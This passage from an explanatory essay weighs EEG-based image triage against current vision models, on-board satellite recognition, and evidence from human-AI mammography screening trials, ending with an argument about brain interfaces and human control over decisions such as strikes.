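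An owner with ten processors could finish the computing in five minutes. Every method also needs someone to check the flagged chips, and a model that responds badly to the phrase would produce a long and nearly useless list. The text prompt therefore takes the least work only for targets that the model already associates with the right words.

For other targets, finding the first ten examples may take the most time. If one chip in a thousand contains a target, a person spending one second on each chip would need about 2.8 hours to find ten. With the hit and false-alarm rates from the earlier worked example, an EEG viewer would need 21 minutes to view 12,500 chips, and an analyst would need about as long to check the flagged ones. Using EEG would save about two hours before a detector took over the rest of the search.

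That is a real but small use for a fast viewer, because the saving comes only once per target. The viewer might not need an EEG cap, since checking the few chips around each button press would take seconds.

### Recognition aboard satellites

No viewer can be present in orbit, and sending every picture to a person on the ground would use up the radio bandwidth that operators want to save by processing images on board.

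Earlier satellites carried models for fixed tasks. UN-SPIDER's *AI-Enabled Onboard Edge Computing for Satellite Intelligence in Disaster Management* lists cloud detection, vessel identification and flood mapping. Operators could improve such a model by sending pictures down, retraining it on Earth and sending the new weights back up. *Flight Demonstration of On Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT* (2026) describes earlier work that used this method.

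Pretrained models need much smaller updates. According to NASA, adding a task to Prithvi, a model from NASA and IBM, requires uploading only a small extra package. Researchers in South Australia ran a compressed version of Prithvi on a satellite and on the International Space Station. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) reports that a power fault prevented the camera from taking live pictures during testing, so the team used images uploaded from Earth. The test showed that the software worked in space but did not show whether it could recognise new scenes there.

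A vision-language model needs only a new prompt to look for a new kind of object. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026) reports that such a model first ran entirely aboard a satellite on 16 April 2026. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the company Loft Orbital ran Gemma 3, a small Google model, on the YAM-9 satellite. Nield (2026), in *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing*, reports 88.2% accuracy on 7,960 images in ground tests. The categories were broad, such as beaches and residential areas, which are much easier to identify than a single launcher in a forest. By July the satellite had analysed only two live pictures.

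The satellite company Planet (2026) came closer to military search on 25 March, when its Pelican-4 satellite detected aeroplanes at an airport in Alice Springs. The company reports 80% "detection accuracy" but doesn't give the number of planes or false alarms. The detector was looking for a known category of object. It could cut the time customers wait to learn of a detection from hours to minutes.

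Computing power in orbit is increasing too. *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026) notes that the Starcloud-1 satellite carries an Nvidia H100, a close relative of the processor on which Carion and colleagues timed SAM 3. But if such a satellite sends down only the pictures it flags, nobody on the ground can notice a target in the pictures it discards.

### What a current model would leave for EEG to add

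Adding EEG will probably improve newer detectors less than it improved older ones on common targets, such as vehicles at night. For unfamiliar targets, the improvement depends on how much information the model has about the target.

The earlier formula for combining two independent sources gives a rough estimate of how much EEG adds to a vision model. Suppose the model has an AUC of only 0.60 when given a text prompt for an unfamiliar target, and an EEG decoder reaches 0.818, as in the night-time experiment by Cui and colleagues. The best combination then has an AUC of about 0.83, almost all of it due to the viewer's EEG. If a few labelled examples raise the model's AUC to 0.95, the combination reaches about 0.97, so EEG adds only 0.02. The model's AUCs are assumptions, but they show that EEG could be very valuable for a new target and lose most of that value once someone has labelled a few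 examples.

How much EEG can help also depends on the type of target. SAM 3 failed on airports and golf courses when it was given only their names, but these are large and a person can often recognise them at a glance, so EEG could correct many such errors. It would be less useful for a three-pixel boat, which the viewer and the model would probably both miss.

No published study appears to have used the same unfamiliar military targets to compare a current vision model, viewers whose EEG is decoded and viewers who press a button. Such an experiment would need a type of installation or vehicle that is missing from public image collections, so that the model could not have learned its name. The viewers and the model would get the same description of the target, then one picture of it, then ten. The EEG decoders would have to be trained on a different target, because otherwise they would have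 examples that the model lacked.

All three would score the same chips, at most one in a hundred of which would contain a target. Some viewers would press a button and others would only watch, so that hand movements could not contribute to the EEG scores. Another group would press a button while viewing only the chips that the model had not confidently rated as empty, with more time for each. The experimenters would report the AUC, the false-alarm rate at a fixed hit rate, and all human time, including calibration and checking. EEG would be worth using in the search only if it found targets that the model missed and the button-pressers could not find in the same time.

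## What the record says about keeping people in the task of seeing

People can search images without wearing EEG caps, so the value of human viewers is a broader question than the value of EEG triage. It concerns the perceptual loop, the part of a system in which a person or a program decides what is in a picture. People could leave that task to a program and still decide what to do about what it finds. The evidence on human viewers is better in medicine than in military imagery, because researchers have tested AI on large numbers of scans and could check later who had cancer.

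### Replacement, different errors and responsibility

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a bold version of the view that people are needed only until machines improve. He said in 2016 that AI would do a radiologist's job better within five years, or ten at most, and that people should stop training radiologists (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in Fortune). The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Richard Sutton nods in agreement in a video of the talk.

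*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes a more general argument from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. General methods based on search and learning then overtook those programs as computing got cheaper. Sutton's examples of discarded vision methods include SIFT features, which Kapoor and colleagues had combined with EEG in 2008.

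Sutton's conclusion doesn't transfer directly to EEG triage, because he was writing about knowledge that researchers build into programs. An EEG triage system contains almost no human knowledge about missile sites and relies on a viewer's perception of each new picture. His premise that computing gets cheaper over time, while an hour of an analyst's attention does not, still applies. Anyone who uses people to make up for weak software assumes that the software will stay weak. DARPA made that assumption in 2005, and it still looked reasonable when the last prototypes were ready about six years later.

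In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that human effort moves to designing the networks and labeling the training images. He thinks Sutton leaves out the cost of that work. Marcum's missile-site detector, for example, depended on a list of sites that someone had already compiled. But one set of labels can serve a search of millions of chips, so Brooks's argument supports a role for people in training the machine and much less of one in the search.

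Other researchers expect people to stay useful even alongside a better machine, because the two make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups combining people and AI models beat groups of only people or only AI models, and attributes this to errors that cancel out. The study covered more than 40,000 diagnoses, but they were based on case descriptions, so it is only indirect evidence about looking at images.

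The argument that people should remain responsible for decisions doesn't depend on accuracy. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, want radiologists to make the final decision to call a woman back for more tests. They believe this reduces false alarms and satisfies existing legal requirements, whereas the law and ethics of letting AI read scans alone are unsettled. A military version of the argument would be that someone must be able to refuse a strike and answer for ordering it, however good the detector is.

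### Radiology after Hinton's ten years

The ten years in Hinton's prediction ended in 2026, and radiologists still have plenty of work. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) found them in high demand. According to The Decoder, the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic rose from about 260 in 2016 to over 400.

Those figures are stronger evidence against Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists than against his prediction about accuracy. The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the talk, draws the same distinction. Radiologists do more than detect things in images, and demand for scans can grow. Hinton was closer to the truth about accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compares a Google system with the first radiologist to read each of 115,973 British mammograms. The AI found 54.1% of the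 cancers and the radiologists 43.7%. Both percentages are low partly because the totals include cancers that doctors diagnosed up to 39 months later. The AI also wrongly flagged about 57 of every 1,000 women without cancer, compared with 48 for the radiologists.

### When combinations beat both partners

If people and machines make different errors, a combination should do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier experiments). They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

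They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score together − average score of the better partner alone) / standard deviation of the scores

| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |

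AI usually helped people, but on average the person or the AI, whichever was better at the task, would have done better alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the opposite. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. The gap between the second and third rows matters more, because it suggests that adding a person helps while people are better at the task than the machine and hurts once the machine is better.

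This seems to conflict with the earlier formula for combining sources, in which even a weak second source helps, but that formula assumes that the better source gets more weight. A program set the weights in the EEG fusion studies, whereas in over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the final decision was made by a person who saw the AI's answer first and had to judge how far to trust it.

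Two tasks from one of the experiments show how much this judgement matters. The last two rows of the table are estimates that assume people and the program made errors independently, and that people kept their answer whenever it matched the program's.

| | Fake hotel reviews | Types of bird |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with the program's advice | 69% | 90% |
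| When only one was right, how often people chose correctly | about 60% | about 86% |
| How often they would have by always following the better partner | about 69% | about 61% |

People could tell when the program was wrong about the birds, but on the reviews they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust a machine's answers. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference across the experiments.

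A simple calculation shows why the person's job gets harder as the machine improves. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and r the share of its right answers that the person wrongly overturns. Then

change in accuracy = e · c − (1 − e) · r

Suppose the person corrects 60% of the machine's errors. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, the person can overturn up to 6.7% of its right answers before adding more errors than they remove. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the limit is 0.6%. A person whose skill stays the same can therefore go from reducing total errors to increasing them as the software improves, even while catching most of its mistakes.

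Most of these experiments had people and AI make the same complete decision. Only three divided the work in advance, giving each the part it did better. Their average g was +0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps or hurts.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening provides a much larger test of dividing the work. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* ranks breast screening and colonoscopy as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors find things in images, because both have randomised trials.

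In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists knew the score. For scores of 8 or higher, they first read the scan unaided, then looked again with the program's marks on suspicious places.

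The accuracy figures below come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The number of readings comes from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | Two radiologists | AI with one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
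| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

The AI group therefore had better detection with 44% less reading. Lång and colleagues had found the same reduction in an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women. The difference between the groups in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance.

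The saving came from how well the program sorted the scans. Lång and colleagues give the breakdown for the interim group.

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

About 7% of the scans contained 85% of the cancers found, so the second radiologist could concentrate on those and skip the rest. Lång and colleagues also wanted the scores to influence how radiologists read the scans. They expected fewer false alarms on scans labeled low-risk and fewer missed cancers on scans labeled high-risk.

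The program also learned from more than 10,000 marked cancers that biopsies had confirmed, including some that radiologists had missed even though they were visible on earlier scans. A program trained this way can learn to avoid some human errors. Detectors for aerial images usually learn from boxes that people drew, so they are more likely to miss objects that the annotators overlooked.

The radiologists often disagreed with the program. For the 490 scans with the highest scores, they had instructions to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back 189 women, of whom 136 had cancer. Some of the other 301 may have had cancers that appeared later.

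The trial changed the number of readers, the information they had and the marks on the scans all at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Radiologists did better with AI than without it, but because the trial had no group in which AI worked alone, it can't show whether AI did better with radiologists than it would have done by itself.

### Scans that nobody reads

A Spanish trial went further and had no person read most of the scans. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes how researchers read the scans of 31,301 women in two ways. In the first, two radiologists read every scan. In the second, the program declared low-risk scans normal by itself, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. According to Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the second method left radiologists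 with about a third of the scans. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but 14.8% more women were called back for tests.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of past scans with a similar result. Sending radiologists only the scans that AI rated as high-risk would have cut their reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The Swedish figures are similar. Leaving the scans that scored 1 to 7 unread would have saved radiologists about two thirds of their remaining readings and missed at most six of 244 cancers, or 2.5%. Some of those six women may have reported a lump, which the program had no data on.

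Using AI as an extra reader, by contrast, increases workload. In a British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI checked scans after two radiologists had read them. The extra check found more cancers, but raised the workload by 6% and the number of women called back by 11.3%. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* that another British trial, with 700,000 women, is testing whether AI can replace the second radiologist.

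These results support replacing people on easy, empty images and keeping them on suspicious ones. Marcum and colleagues divided the work the same way when they had people check 2,079 candidate places instead of the whole search area.

Misses are harder to measure in military imagery than in cancer screening. A cancer that everyone misses usually shows up later in medical records, so hospitals can measure what their program overlooks, but a missed launcher may never appear in any record. Adversaries also camouflage their equipment, a problem cancer screening doesn't have. Even without camouflage, the Google system needed new thresholds when it moved from stored scans to live ones at 12 sites, because the images differed.

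### Over-reliance and rare targets

People can rely on a machine too much or too little, and Vaccaro and colleagues cite evidence of both. According to Lång and colleagues, an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious places on mammograms increased false alarms and costs so much that its use in screening could not be justified. The newer program puts similar marks on the scans, so the difference probably lies more in its accuracy than in how it presents its advice.

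Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful over-reliance in the Swedish trial, because the false-alarm rate was the same in both groups. That rules out readers following the program's false alarms, but readers could also trust a low score too much and overlook a cancer. Such misses would show up as more cancers between screenings. The AI group had slightly fewer of these, though the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 18%. The trial enrolled women for only about 20 months, and Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow as readers get used to a program that is nearly always right.

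Rare targets make this worse. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* suggests that radiologists who spend most of their time on normal images may become more likely to miss abnormal ones. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour. At that rate, a radiologist reading the Swedish scans that scored 1 to 7 would find one cancer every 100 hours. Few people could stay attentive enough to be a reliable safeguard on such images.

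An EEG cap would not solve the problem, because a viewer whose attention has lapsed produces little or no P300. Machine sorting helps more because it changes what the person sees. One in 14 of the Swedish scans that scored 10 contained a cancer, which gives the reader a reason to look carefully.

### Responsibility without looking at every picture

Accuracy figures cannot refute the argument from responsibility, but they affect what it requires. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including beside a more accurate machine if the person prevents rare, very costly errors. The earlier calculation treats all errors as equal. If correcting one machine error is worth k times the harm of overturning one right answer, the person is worth having as long as

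k · e · c > (1 − e) · r

Suppose a machine is wrong 1% of the time, and leaving an error in place does 100 times as much harm as overturning a right answer (k = 100). A person who corrects 60% of the machine's errors can then overturn up to about 60% of its right answers before doing more harm than good. This supports giving people a veto over strikes when wrongly cancelling one does far less harm than wrongly carrying one out. It does not support letting people order strikes that the machine's evidence does not justify.

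A veto is useful only to someone with the information and time to use it. The people who planned the strike on the school in Minab reportedly had outdated data. An up-to-date database and the authority to hold back a strike would have given them more control over it than a faster view of the building.

People can also keep control of a search without viewing every image. They can choose the target and the threshold, and check a random sample of the images the machine discards. If they carefully check n of these images and find no targets, they can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of all the discarded images contain one. Showing that the share is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 images, or a little over eight hours at one second each. The check is a lot of work, but it lets people estimate the machine's misses, which they can't do by reviewing only its detections.

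Responsibility is therefore a strong reason to have people decide what to do, but a weaker reason to have them look at the images. It justifies having a person look when the image contains something that bears on the decision, such as children near a target, and the person has time to notice it.

### From EEG triage to merging with machines

The EEG triage experiments give little support to the idea that people could keep control of fast machines by connecting their brains to them more closely. The systems did detect a person's judgement from brain signals before the hand could respond, and a better interface might do this faster and for more kinds of thought.

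Reading the brain instead of waiting for a button press saves about 0.35 seconds by Kruse's figures, which is little compared with the time most judgements take. A radiologist who reads 50 scans an hour spends 72 seconds on each, so the saving would be about half of one percent. The Swedish radiologists finished sooner because they had fewer scans to read, and reading their brain signals would have made almost no difference.

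A faster readout also cannot add information the viewer doesn't have. A perfect decoder could recover everything in the viewer's brain about the picture, including some things the viewer would not have reported, but not a detail the viewer's eyes never picked up. Once a machine detects nearly everything the viewer notices, reading the viewer's judgement sooner adds cost but little benefit.

Even a perfect detection signal would carry very little. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equal odds. The information per chip is

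I = H(flag) − H(flag | contents)

where H is uncertainty in bits, before and after someone learns whether the chip holds a target. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, I is about 0.002 bits. At ten chips a second, that is 0.02 bits a second. With a flawless viewer and a flawless decoder it would rise only to 0.11, because the answer is nearly always "no". The task limits the flow of information at least as much as the electrodes do.

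A more serious problem for control is that detecting a target is not the same as deciding to act. The decoder that Marathe and colleagues tested often flagged unarmed people, even though the viewers could tell them from armed ones. The P300 is also largely involuntary, unlike a button press, which is slower but deliberate. Someone who notices an armed man and decides not to shoot may produce the same signal as someone who decides to shoot. Wiring that signal to a weapon would remove a person's chance to refuse, and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for a reaction they could not withhold.

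Supporters of brain interfaces can fairly reply that P300 triage used one crude signal from the scalp, and that future interfaces could convey doubt, intentions or the details of what someone has seen. *GALA* and the two-target experiment by Li, Wei and colleagues already went beyond detection by recovering what someone had seen, but neither tested whether the interface helped anyone make or control a decision.

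To support the larger idea, experimenters would have to give the same people the same task with a current AI system, once with the brain interface and once with ordinary controls such as speech, keys and eye tracking. They would allow equal time in both conditions, score the final decisions, and include a control with shuffled brain recordings. In some trials the machine should take a wrong action, to test whether people stop it more often with the interface. Experimenters would also need to count the commands the interface sent when the person had only noticed something or had changed their mind.
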